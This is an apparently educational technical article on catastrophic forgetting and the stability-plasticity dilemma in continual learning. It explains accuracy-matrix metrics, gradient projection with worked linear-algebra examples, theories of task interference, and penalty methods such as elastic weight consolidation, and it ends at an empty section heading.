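# The Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Continual Learning and Gradient Projection Against Old Inputs

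## What are stability and plasticity, and how are they measured?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Neural networks do this badly because they store what they learn from every task in the same weights, the adjustable numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Training on a later task changes those weights, and performance on earlier tasks can collapse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Methods that prevent this often make the network worse at learning the new task. Stability is how well performance on earlier tasks survives later training, and plasticity is how well the model learns the current task. The stability-plasticity dilemma is the difficulty of achieving both.

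Gradient projection, one proposed solution to the dilemma, removes the part of each weight update that lies in the directions spanned by earlier tasks' inputs. The remaining update is meant to leave the network's outputs on those tasks unchanged.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and classifies 95% of new photographs correctly. Training then continues on cows and horses, without the cat and dog photographs. Before long the network handles cows and horses well but does little better than guessing on cats and dogs. It could have learned both tasks if it had trained on all four animals mixed together. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this contrast to argue that limited network capacity does not cause the forgetting. They also note that practitioners in industry tend to retrain periodically from scratch on all the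 data, which takes a lot of computation.

### Where the dilemma comes from

The term "stability-plasticity dilemma" predates its use in deep learning. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces it to his 1980 paper and illustrates it with faces, since people learn to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting their family's faces. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, built a network model around the problem. The network had to be plastic enough to learn significant new events, yet remain stable when events were irrelevant or often repeated. It has two interacting parts. An attentional subsystem refines existing categories, and an orienting subsystem resets it when an unfamiliar input arrives, so that the network can form a new category without recoding an old one. They argued that the attentional subsystem alone would be either rigid or unstable.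 Their concern was that a flood of irrelevant experience would gradually erase learned categories, whereas the threat in current usage is usually a new task that matters as much as the old ones.

Researchers had expected some interference, but Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not, and that interference in ordinary networks can be severe. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it knew them all, then on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the figure was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none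 of the original sums right.

People also forget old material when they learn new material, but they do so gradually, which is why forgetting in networks is called "catastrophic". *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found that a range of similar networks rapidly lost well-learned information. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated as learning went on.

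### What the network knows about the task

The difficulty of continual learning depends heavily on what information the network gets at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task an input belongs to, so when shown a cow it only has to choose between cow and horse. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, for example from indoor to outdoor photographs of cats and dogs, and the network isn't told which setting a photograph comes from. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep being added and the network must choose among all the classes so far, so it has to separate cats from cows even though it never saw the two in the same stretch of training.

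Knowing which task an input belongs to narrows the possible answers and lets the designer reserve parts of the network for each task. The reserved part is usually the output head, which is the final classifier layer. A multi-head network has one head per task and must be given the task to select the right one, while a single-head network uses the same head for all tasks. A designer can even train a separate network for every task, which prevents forgetting entirely.

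Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested how much this matters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split it into five tasks of two digits each and ran the same sequence under all three scenarios. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five tasks.

| Scenario | Question at test time | Plain sequential training | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
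| Task-incremental | Which digit of this known pair? | 84.3 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of its pair, pair unknown? | 60.1 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9 | 98.2 |

The 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it got the last pair right and everything else wrong. A protective method's score can differ greatly from one row to the next. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 99.1% in the task-incremental version and 20.6% in the class-incremental one. The 99.1% is less impressive than it looks, because five small separate networks, with the same number of weights in total, reached 99.6%.

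In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) tested their gradient projection method on four main benchmarks. In three of them, the network had a separate head for each task and was told which head to use, which matters when interpreting the results.

### The accuracy table

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed the accuracy table that most of this literature uses. After the network finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task in the sequence and records the accuracies in a new row. With T tasks, this gives a T × T table R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and the bottom row shows the accuracy on every task at the end of training.

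Final average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the bottom row:

ACC = (R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)) / T

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in a task's accuracy between the moment the network learned it and the end of the sequence. The last task has had no time to change, so the average runs over the other T − 1:

BWT = ((R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))) / (T − 1)

A negative BWT means forgetting. A positive one means that later training improved earlier tasks, which can happen but is hard to achieve.

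Many papers print only these two numbers, and neither measures plasticity. The missing quantity is the mean of the diagonal, which *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) and other papers call learning accuracy. It follows from the other two. Multiply BWT by T − 1, and the result is the bottom row's sum minus the diagonal's sum, both without the last task. The last task has the same entry, R(T, T), in the bottom row and on the diagonal, so putting it back into both sums changes nothing. The difference is now T × ACC minus T times the mean just-learned accuracy. Dividing by T and rearranging gives

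mean just-learned accuracy = ACC − ((T − 1) / T) × BWT

The table below gives invented percentages for three binary classification tasks under two ways of training. Plain training does nothing to protect old tasks, while protected training restricts how far the weights may move.

| | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, after task 1 | 96 | 52 | 49 |
| Plain, after task 2 | 84 | 94 | 51 |
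| Plain, after task 3 | 75 | 85 | 92 |
| Protected, after task 1 | 96 | 52 | 49 |
| Protected, after task 2 | 95 | 82 | 51 |
| Protected, after task 3 | 94 | 81 | 77 |

For plain training, ACC is (75 + 85 + 92) / 3 = 84. Accuracy fell by 21 points on task 1 and 9 points on task 2, so BWT is −15. The formula gives a mean just-learned accuracy of 84 + (2/3) × 15 = 94, which matches the mean of the diagonal, (96 + 94 + 92) / 3 = 94.

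Protected training also ends with an ACC of (94 + 81 + 77) / 3 = 84. Its BWT is only −1.5, and its mean just-learned accuracy is 84 + (2/3) × 1.5 = 85. The two networks therefore have the same average accuracy, even though the protected one learned less and kept nearly all of it, while the other learned each task well and then forgot part of it. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi give the extreme case, in which 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one produces the same average as 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one.

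Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommended choosing between models with similar ACC by preferring the one with larger backward and forward transfer (forward transfer being the benefit of earlier training to tasks not yet learned). At equal ACC, a larger BWT always means a lower just-learned accuracy, so preferring a larger BWT favours the less plastic model. In the table above, this would select protected training, though a user who mostly needs the newest task might reasonably prefer the alternative. BWT on its own is even easier to inflate, since a network that stops changing altogether scores exactly zero. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) similarly criticises methods that hold back learning of the current task, because increasing the penalty on weight changes is enough to preserve earlier tasks while leaving the new one only partly learned.

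The formula can also recover mean just-learned accuracy from published results. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's unprotected network had an ACC of 0.53 and a BWT of −0.08 after one pass over each task's data, and 0.43 and −0.40 after five passes. Its mean just-learned accuracy was therefore about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra passes made the network much more accurate on each task just after training, but it forgot so much more that its final average accuracy fell.

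Just-learned accuracy is an imperfect measure of plasticity, partly because it depends on how hard the task is. A score of 77% may be poor on an easy task but the best achievable on a hard one. One remedy is to subtract it from a reference model's accuracy on the same task. The difference is called intransigence, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports it alongside BWT. Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn after long training, even when nothing restricts their updates. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies this effect, usually called plasticity loss. A low just-learned accuracy late in a sequence could therefore come from the protection or from plasticity loss, and running an unprotected network through the same sequence helps to tell them apart.

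Measuring stability by accuracy can overstate how much a network has lost. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later studies showed that this is not always so. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) points out that BWT still misses this quick recovery, and proposes testing networks after they have seen a few examples of the old task again.

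### The linear algebra, on a sheet of graph paper

A vector is a list of numbers. The vector (4, 3) can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin to the point four squares right and three up, and its length is 5 by Pythagoras. When an example passes through the network, the activations that enter a layer also form a vector, called the layer input. A layer fed by 100 units has an input of 100 numbers, but two dimensions are enough to show the ideas.

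The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (4, 3) · (1, 2) = 4 + 6 = 10. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Each unit in a standard layer starts by taking the dot product of its weights with the layer input.

The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by stretching, shrinking or reversing them and adding the results. The vectors (4, 3) and (8, 6) point the same way, so their span is a single line through the origin. Adding any two-dimensional vector off that line to the set expands the span to the whole plane. Lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, are called subspaces.

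Projecting a vector onto a line through the origin means finding the point on the line closest to the vector's tip. For example, we can project the vector g = (1, 2) onto the line through the origin and (4, 3).

- First shrink (4, 3) to length 1, which gives the direction u = (0.8, 0.6).
- The dot product g · u is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the shadow is 2 × u = (1.6, 1.2).
- Subtract the shadow from g, and (−0.6, 0.8) remains.

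The remainder is orthogonal to the line because its dot product with (4, 3) is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. Gradient projection does the same subtraction on weight updates, but uses the span of old layer inputs instead of the line.

A k-dimensional subspace can be described by k directions, u₁ to uₖ. If they all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, the projection of g onto the subspace is the sum of its projections onto each direction. In papers, this sum is written as MMᵀg, where the columns of M are u₁ to uₖ. Mᵀg lists the dot products of g with each direction, and multiplying by M adds up the directions weighted by those dot products. The remainder is g − MMᵀg.

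Real layer inputs do not fall exactly on a line. For example, (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2) lie fairly close to the line through (4, 3), on opposite sides. Together they span the whole sheet, but nearly all of their length runs in one direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find such main directions. It factors a matrix A, whose columns are the vectors, as A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions of length 1, in order of importance. The diagonal of Σ holds one singular value for each direction, and V records how the original vectors combine the directions. The square of a singular value is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along its direction.

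In this example the total squared length is 52. The direction (0.8, 0.6) accounts for 50 of it and (−0.6, 0.8) for the other 2, so the leading direction captures about 96%. Saha and colleagues set an energy threshold, which is the share of the old layer inputs' total squared length that the stored directions must capture. They then keep the smallest number of directions that reaches it. In one experiment they used a threshold of 0.95 for the network's first layer and 0.99 for the others. With the two vectors here, a threshold of 0.95 means storing the leading direction and leaving the perpendicular one free for new learning, while 0.99 requires storing both, which leaves no free direction in two dimensions.

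## Why does learning a new task damage an old one?

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In each layer, that direction depends on the layer's current inputs. If the old task's inputs overlap with the current ones, the step also changes the network's outputs on the old task.

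### One step in one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output Wx. Suppose the target is y and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½‖Wx − y‖². The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then

∇L = (Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where δ is the error, meaning the output minus the target. Each row of this matrix belongs to one output unit and is a multiple of x. The error therefore sets how far a unit's weights move, while the input alone sets the line along which they move.

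This relation is the basis of gradient projection, and Saha and colleagues show that it holds well beyond this simple case. An update from a batch of examples is a sum of such terms, so it lies in the span of the batch's inputs. Nonlinear units or a different loss change δ but not x. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, the patches under the filter take the place of x.

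Now take one step of size η on a new input x′ with error δ′. The weights become W − ηδ′x′ᵀ, so the output for an old input x changes by

−η δ′ (x′ · x)

This expression does not contain the old target, so the old output changes whether or not it was already correct, unless the two inputs are orthogonal.

For example, suppose a single output unit has weights (1, 0). The old input is (1, 0) with target 1, which the unit predicts correctly. The new input is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0, and the step size is 1.

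- The output for the new input is 0.6, so the error is 0.6.
- The gradient is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).
- Subtracting it gives the weights (0.64, −0.48).
- The new output is now 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, as desired.
- The old output has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

The formula predicts the same drop, since the inputs' dot product is 0.6 and −1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36.

The weights (1, −0.75) would have let the unit meet both targets, giving 1 for the old input and 0 for the new one. Gradient projection moves toward these weights by removing the part of each step that lies along the old input, (1, 0). Plain gradient descent reached different weights because it took the shortest path to a correct new output, and that path ran partly along the old input.

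Over many steps, the changes to an old output add up. Many networks use units whose activations are never negative, so the dot product of two hidden-layer inputs cannot be negative either. When the errors also keep the same sign for a while, every step pushes the old output the same way. Hinton and colleagues expected the changes mostly to cancel, as they would if the products δ′(x′ · x) were as often positive as negative.

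### What depth adds

In a deep network, this happens in every layer at once. To a first approximation, a small step on a new example changes the loss on an old one by −η times the dot product of their gradients. If the dot product is negative, the step increases the loss on the old example. Within one layer, the dot product equals (δ · δ′)(x · x′), so it depends on the errors δ and δ′ as well as the inputs x and x′.

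*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tests this idea on language models. The researchers sorted the questions whose gradients conflicted with the new task's into thirds by the strength of the conflict. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the questions in the third with the strongest conflict (137 questions) and 1.4% in the third with the weakest (4 questions). The difference was smaller on a set of medical questions, at 62.8% against 20.6%.

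Once a network has fully learned the old task, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so this first-order effect nearly vanishes. The damage then depends on curvature, which is how steeply the old loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. It rises steeply in only a tiny fraction of directions, so we might expect an update for an unrelated task to miss them.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that a new task's update falls disproportionately on the directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. Nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions. Random changes to the weights caused negligible forgetting by comparison. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment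 of text, so similar data cannot fully explain it.

Peng and colleagues trace the damage to the weights that the old task leaves behind. Training tends to produce weight matrices that pass on a few directions strongly and the rest weakly. The old task's sensitivity and the new task's gradient both depend on these matrices, so both concentrate in the same few directions. Peng and colleagues prove this only for deep networks without nonlinear units. Without those units, the effect is minimal with one layer and jumps when a second is added. The one-layer formula therefore gives the basic mechanism but can badly underestimate the damage in a deep network.

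Depth causes another kind of damage. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so changes to early layers shift the inputs of later ones, even if the later weights stay the same. Suppose the output head has weights (1, 0) and is frozen after the old task, and an old example used to reach it as (1, 0). If training on a new task changes that input to (0.6, 0.8), the head's output falls from 1 to 0.6. If the two features swap places, giving (0, 1), the output falls to 0, although a new head with weights (0, 1) would restore it to 1.

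Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use this kind of swap in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue that accuracy can indicate total forgetting even when the network has lost no information.

### How much of the old task survives

Researchers can check whether forgetting comes from a misaligned head or from lost information by freezing the rest of the network and training a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the old task's data. Because this requires the old data, it is mainly a diagnostic tool.

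Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, applied it to ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the network on ten tasks of ten classes each, with 50 passes over each task's data and no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 77.0% to 9.4%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Yet when they trained a fresh head after each of the ten tasks, its accuracy on the first task averaged 69.6%, or about 90% of the original figure. (Their text puts it at roughly 70% of original performance, which treats the accuracy itself as the ratio.)

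They also report that the recoverable knowledge occupies about 8 of the 512 available directions, and that this number does not grow as the network learns more tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted how many directions the new classifier needed to keep 90% of its accuracy, and a linear classifier for ten classes cannot use more than ten. Their measurement of drift is more informative. By the end, the main directions of the first task's features had turned by an average of 65°, and recovery was worse at checkpoints where these directions had turned further. That correlation (−0.86) comes from ten checkpoints, with one architecture and one dataset.

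In a companion experiment in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), Trivedi and Melwani found that first-task accuracy fell from 54.8% to zero and that a fresh head brought it back to 41.5%. That is 76% of the original accuracy, or 66% if the original was the 63.0% given elsewhere in the paper. They also trained a probe on each of the network's four blocks of layers. The table shows each probe's accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

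| Features from | Just after task 1 | After all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (earliest) | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| Block 2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Block 3 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Block 4 (last) | 61.6 | 46.8 |

Nearly all the loss is in the last block and the head. Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure to access knowledge that the network still has. But a probe may succeed even if the network has retained nothing specific to the first task, because early layers mostly detect general features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for any photograph. The table fits this explanation, since the earliest block did at least as well as the last one from the start.

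In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) trained one network on 19 image tasks in sequence and a second on the same sequence with one task left out. They then compared how well a probe could learn the omitted task from each network. For each of the first nine tasks, the network that had seen the task led by 12 to 23 percentage points immediately after training on it. By the end of the sequence, its lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, often no larger than the margin of error, so the network that had never seen the task was almost as good a basis for learning it.

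This is strong evidence against treating recovered accuracy as surviving memory. Trivedi and Melwani ran no such comparison, so much of their 69.6% could reflect what the network would have learned from the other nine tasks anyway. Hess and colleagues propose measuring forgetting as the accuracy lost after a task divided by the accuracy gained while learning it. By that measure, forgetting was about as severe in the features as in the outputs, except on the first few tasks.

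They also found that forgetting affects future learning. When they saved a copy of the network after every task and combined the copies' features, a probe on an unseen task scored 36.5 points higher than it did on an untrained network. The gain was 24.9 points with the single network that had forgotten earlier tasks.

How much of the forgetting comes from a misaligned head and how much from damaged features also depends on the set-up. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found a large gap between the two kinds of forgetting when all tasks shared one head, and a much smaller gap when each task had its own. A shared head keeps changing as it learns new classes, while a separate one stays as it was. In pretrained networks, the features barely deteriorated.

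Their theory describes what happens to old features late in training, when the network fits its current data almost perfectly. Updates then affect only the directions that separate the current classes. The remaining information about the old classes lies outside those directions, so the updates don't maintain it, and weight decay (a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step) gradually erases it. Replay, which mixes old examples into training, prevents this loss even with a small store of examples, but realigning the head requires a much larger store.

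### When similar tasks interfere

Overlap between tasks can help the old task as well as damage it, so tasks with nothing in common are not always the safest. If both tasks use their shared features in the same way, a step that improves the new task can also move the old outputs in the right direction.

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, make this precise for very wide networks with a single shared head. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on the first task's training data after learning a second is

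forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures how far the features that determine the answers lie in directions common to both tasks. Rule similarity measures how closely the tasks agree on the answers those features should produce. The formula gives no forgetting if both similarities are 0.8, or if both are 0. If relevant-feature similarity is 0.8 but rule similarity is only 0.1, forgetting is 1.4, which is worse than the error of 1 the network would get by always outputting zero. Overlap in irrelevant features, such as a common background, made no difference in the experiments.

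This may explain some apparently contradictory findings listed in *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026). Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, while Doan and colleagues found that it increased as tasks became more aligned. Tasks of intermediate similarity may share enough features to interfere with each other, but too few rules for the interference to be harmless.

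Shan and colleagues also found that deeper networks forgot less of the first task after learning a second, on every benchmark they tried. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that depth steers updates towards the old task's most sensitive directions, but the two theories cover different cases. In Shan and colleagues' networks the hidden weights hardly change, so training on the old task does not produce the lopsided weight matrices to which Peng and colleagues attribute the effect. Which theory applies better probably depends on how much a network's features change during training.

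Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for linear models with more weights than training examples. They assumed random inputs and trained on each task until the model fitted its examples perfectly. With p weights, n examples per task and no noise, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

F = −r(1 − r)‖w₁‖² + (1 − r)‖w₂ − w₁‖², where r = 1 − n/p

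Here w₁ and w₂ are the ideal weights for the two tasks, and F is the increase in the squared distance between the model's weights and w₁. Suppose n is half of p and both ideal vectors have length 1. If the tasks are identical, F is −0.25, so learning the second task improves the model on the first. F is 0.75 if the ideal vectors are orthogonal and 1.75 if they are opposite.

With more than two tasks, forgetting can fall as tasks become less similar. The full formula shows that a dissimilar earlier task can leave the model worse at a later task even right after learning it, so there is less to forget. A low forgetting score, like a good backward transfer score, can therefore reflect poor learning.

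The same caution applies to model size. Lin and colleagues show that forgetting goes to zero as the number of weights grows and the number of examples stays fixed, because random inputs in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. But in that limit, their formula for test error approaches the error of a model with all its weights at zero, so the model forgets nothing only because it has learned almost nothing that carries over to new examples.

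### When plain training forgets little

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove that under some conditions a network with one hidden layer can learn a sequence of tasks well without any protection against forgetting. Each task has two classes, and each class forms two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so a straight line cannot separate the classes. The cluster centres of different tasks are orthogonal, and the noise around them is low.

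In this network, the effect of a new example on an old one depends on the square of their dot product, with a sign set by the new example's label. Since the centres are orthogonal, only overlap from noise remains, and with enough examples the positive and negative effects largely cancel. Forgetting then becomes arbitrarily small as the input dimension d grows, provided three further conditions hold:

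- Each task has on the order of d²K examples, where K is the number of tasks.
- The hidden layer has on the order of d⁸K⁴ units.
- Training stops early, with the step size times the number of steps on the order of d².

The required width is far beyond what is practical. Ignoring constants, two tasks with ten input dimensions would need 1.6 billion hidden units. In experiments, the same trends appeared in much smaller networks, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 units made almost no difference. Width alone does not remove forgetting, because the overlap from noise remains.

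Taheri and colleagues also found that giving later tasks more data reduced forgetting of the first task, including on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Cao and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this, because less data per task went with higher final accuracy and better backward transfer. The number of training steps probably explains the difference. Cao and colleagues' network saw each example once, so more data meant more steps, whereas Taheri and colleagues compared different amounts of data at the same number of steps, so more data meant less noise in each step. When Taheri and colleagues doubled the number of steps, the network initially learned the first task better, but its loss on that task was higher by the end of the sequence.

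## Does protecting old tasks have to cost new learning?

Protecting old tasks can make new ones harder to learn for three reasons. The tasks may require different outputs for the same input, the network may lack the capacity for both, or the method may block changes that would not have harmed the old tasks. A better update rule can fix only the third.

### Conflicting demands and limited capacity

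Suppose an old task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0) and a new task requires 0. No weights satisfy both, however large the network, and the best compromise under squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for both tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the same point about agents that learn by trial and error in changing conditions. Even an agent with room for both old and new estimates has to decide which to keep and which to update as conditions change.

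The conflict disappears if the network is given the task's identity. Adding a third component that is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one changes the two inputs to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The weights (1, 0, −1) then give both outputs. Using a separate output head for each task also removes the conflict.

Limited capacity is a different problem because a larger network does help. If a linear unit with two weights outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), it has to output 2 for (1, 1). It can't learn a new task that needs 0 for (1, 1) without changing its old outputs, even though no input has two conflicting targets. An extra feature that is active only for (1, 1) would let it do both.

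### One set of weights for both tasks

Vectors are linearly independent if none lies in the span of the others. If a linear layer's old and new inputs are linearly independent when taken together, one weight matrix can fit both tasks exactly, whatever the targets are.

To see why, put all the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the desired outputs as the columns of Y. Linear independence means that XᵀX has an inverse, so we can set

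W = Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying by X gives WX = Y, an exact fit. The layer needs at least as many input dimensions as old and new examples combined.

The layer can also reach an exact fit without disturbing the old outputs on the way. Take a single new input x′ with error δ′, and let x′⊥ be what remains of x′ after subtracting its projection onto the old-input subspace. Independence guarantees that x′⊥ is not zero. The change

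ΔW = −δ′x′⊥ᵀ / ‖x′⊥‖²

has no effect on any old input, because x′⊥ is orthogonal to all of them, and it removes the new error completely. In the earlier example, with old input (1, 0), new input (0.6, 0.8) and error 0.6, the remainder is (0, 0.8) and the change is (0, −0.75). This leads to the weights (1, −0.75) given there.

A linear layer can fit any targets if its inputs are linearly independent, but independence isn't necessary. If one input is the sum of two others, the layer can still fit all three as long as that input's target is the sum of the other two targets.

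Some progress on a new task may be possible even when an exact fit isn't. *Generalized Residual Closure* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for models in which old outputs and new errors change linearly with the weights. Some weight change will reduce the new error while preserving the old outputs unless the new task's gradient lies entirely in the span of the directions that affect those outputs.

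Networks with several layers have even more freedom, since many weight settings compute the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe all the optimal weight settings of a two-layer linear network. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves every output unchanged, so the weights and hidden activations can change a lot without affecting performance. A method that protects the old outputs therefore allows at least as many changes as one that freezes the old weights or activations.

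### Noise, test data and depth

The existence argument covers only the training examples. An exact fit reproduces any errors in their labels, and it can be sensitive to small changes in the input when old and new inputs are nearly parallel. Suppose the new input is (0.96, 0.28) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The weights that fit both tasks are now about (1, −3.43). An old test input of (1, 0.1), close to the training input, gives 0.66 instead of 1. With the weights (1, −0.75), it would give 0.93.

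Learning tasks separately can also produce worse features, even if nothing is forgotten. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, randomly divided standard image collections into four chunks. They trained one network on each chunk in turn, kept a copy after every chunk, and combined the copies' features so that none were lost. They trained a second network on all the chunks received so far, for the same number of steps. Linear probes consistently did better on the second network's features. The researchers attribute this to features that are useful across chunks but unnecessary for fitting any one of them.

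Replaying about 15% of the old images roughly matched the combined copies, and replaying 30% closed half of the remaining gap to joint training. So part of the shortfall probably comes from never training on the old and new data together, which an update rule would not fix even if it perfectly preserved old outputs.

The argument is harder to apply to deep networks because training the early layers changes the inputs to the later ones. Freezing the early layers avoids this by limiting the argument to the last layer, but the frozen features may suit the new task badly. If every layer trains, an update that preserves old outputs for a tiny step may still alter them over a full one. Li and colleagues add that a good solution may exist even when no small step is safe, since the network might reach it by a longer route.

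### What a guarantee would require

Even if suitable weights exist, an algorithm has to find them without the old data. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) examines what an algorithm would need to succeed every time. Each task has a criterion, such as an average loss below some level. An algorithm is optimal if, for any sequence from a given family of tasks, its weights after each task meet the criteria for that task and all earlier ones. Each task rules out some weight settings, and the algorithm must always find one that no task so far has ruled out.

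"Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard" proves that, under mild conditions, an optimal algorithm needs perfect memory. It must be able to reconstruct at least one solution from every group of equivalent solutions that the tasks so far allow. A future task might accept only one of those groups, so an algorithm that could not reconstruct a solution from that group would fail.

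A learner can have perfect memory without storing every example. If a linear layer must fit old tasks exactly, the weights that still work are the current weights plus any change that has no effect on the old inputs. Describing them all takes only the current weights and a set of directions spanning the old-input subspace, with no more directions than the layer has input dimensions. Gradient projection stores this information, at least approximately. If tasks tolerate small errors, however, each example can set its own limit on the weights, and the memory needed may keep growing.

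The other theorem states that optimal continual learning is NP-hard in general, so researchers do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve every case. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this applies even to linear models that must keep every prediction error below a fixed tolerance. Their example is doubtful because those requirements are linear inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them if the algorithm has stored them all. The claim is more plausible for nonlinear networks, but fitting even a single task exactly is NP-hard for them in general, so the difficulty is not specific to continual learning.

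Neither theorem rules out an algorithm that works on a restricted family of tasks, one that usually works but has no guarantee, or one guaranteed to come close to the optimum. The theorems concern memory and computation, so they don't show that protecting old tasks lowers accuracy on new ones. Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory result to explain why replay tends to be more reliable than penalties on weight changes, since stored examples preserve more information about which solutions still work for the old tasks.

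### How penalties block harmless changes

The best-known penalty method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that a network with many spare weights probably has a good solution for a new task B near its solution for an old task A. While training on B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

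Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of protection. Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters to the old task. It is derived from the Fisher information, which equals the curvature of the old loss near a minimum. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

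Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with a penalty equally strong for every weight. In each task, the network classified handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a fixed order that differed between tasks. The uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

EWC still blocks some harmless changes because it scores each weight separately, while the effect on old outputs depends on how the weights change together. Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, 0.5) and correctly outputs 1 for the old input (1, 1). The new input is (1, −1), also with target 1. Changing the weights to (1, 0) would satisfy both tasks, and plain gradient descent would reach those weights without forgetting because the inputs are orthogonal.

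Under squared error, EWC gives both weights an importance of 1. With λ = 2, the lowest total loss is at (0.75, 0.25), where the new output is only 0.5. The old output is 1 there too, so the penalty halves what the unit learns without protecting anything.

Other methods restrict learning in different ways. Synaptic intelligence (SI) also penalises changes to important weights, but estimates their importance during training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) records the old heads' outputs on the new task's data before training on it, then trains the network to keep producing them. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores old examples and adjusts any update that would increase the loss on them.

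### Changes that the old head ignores

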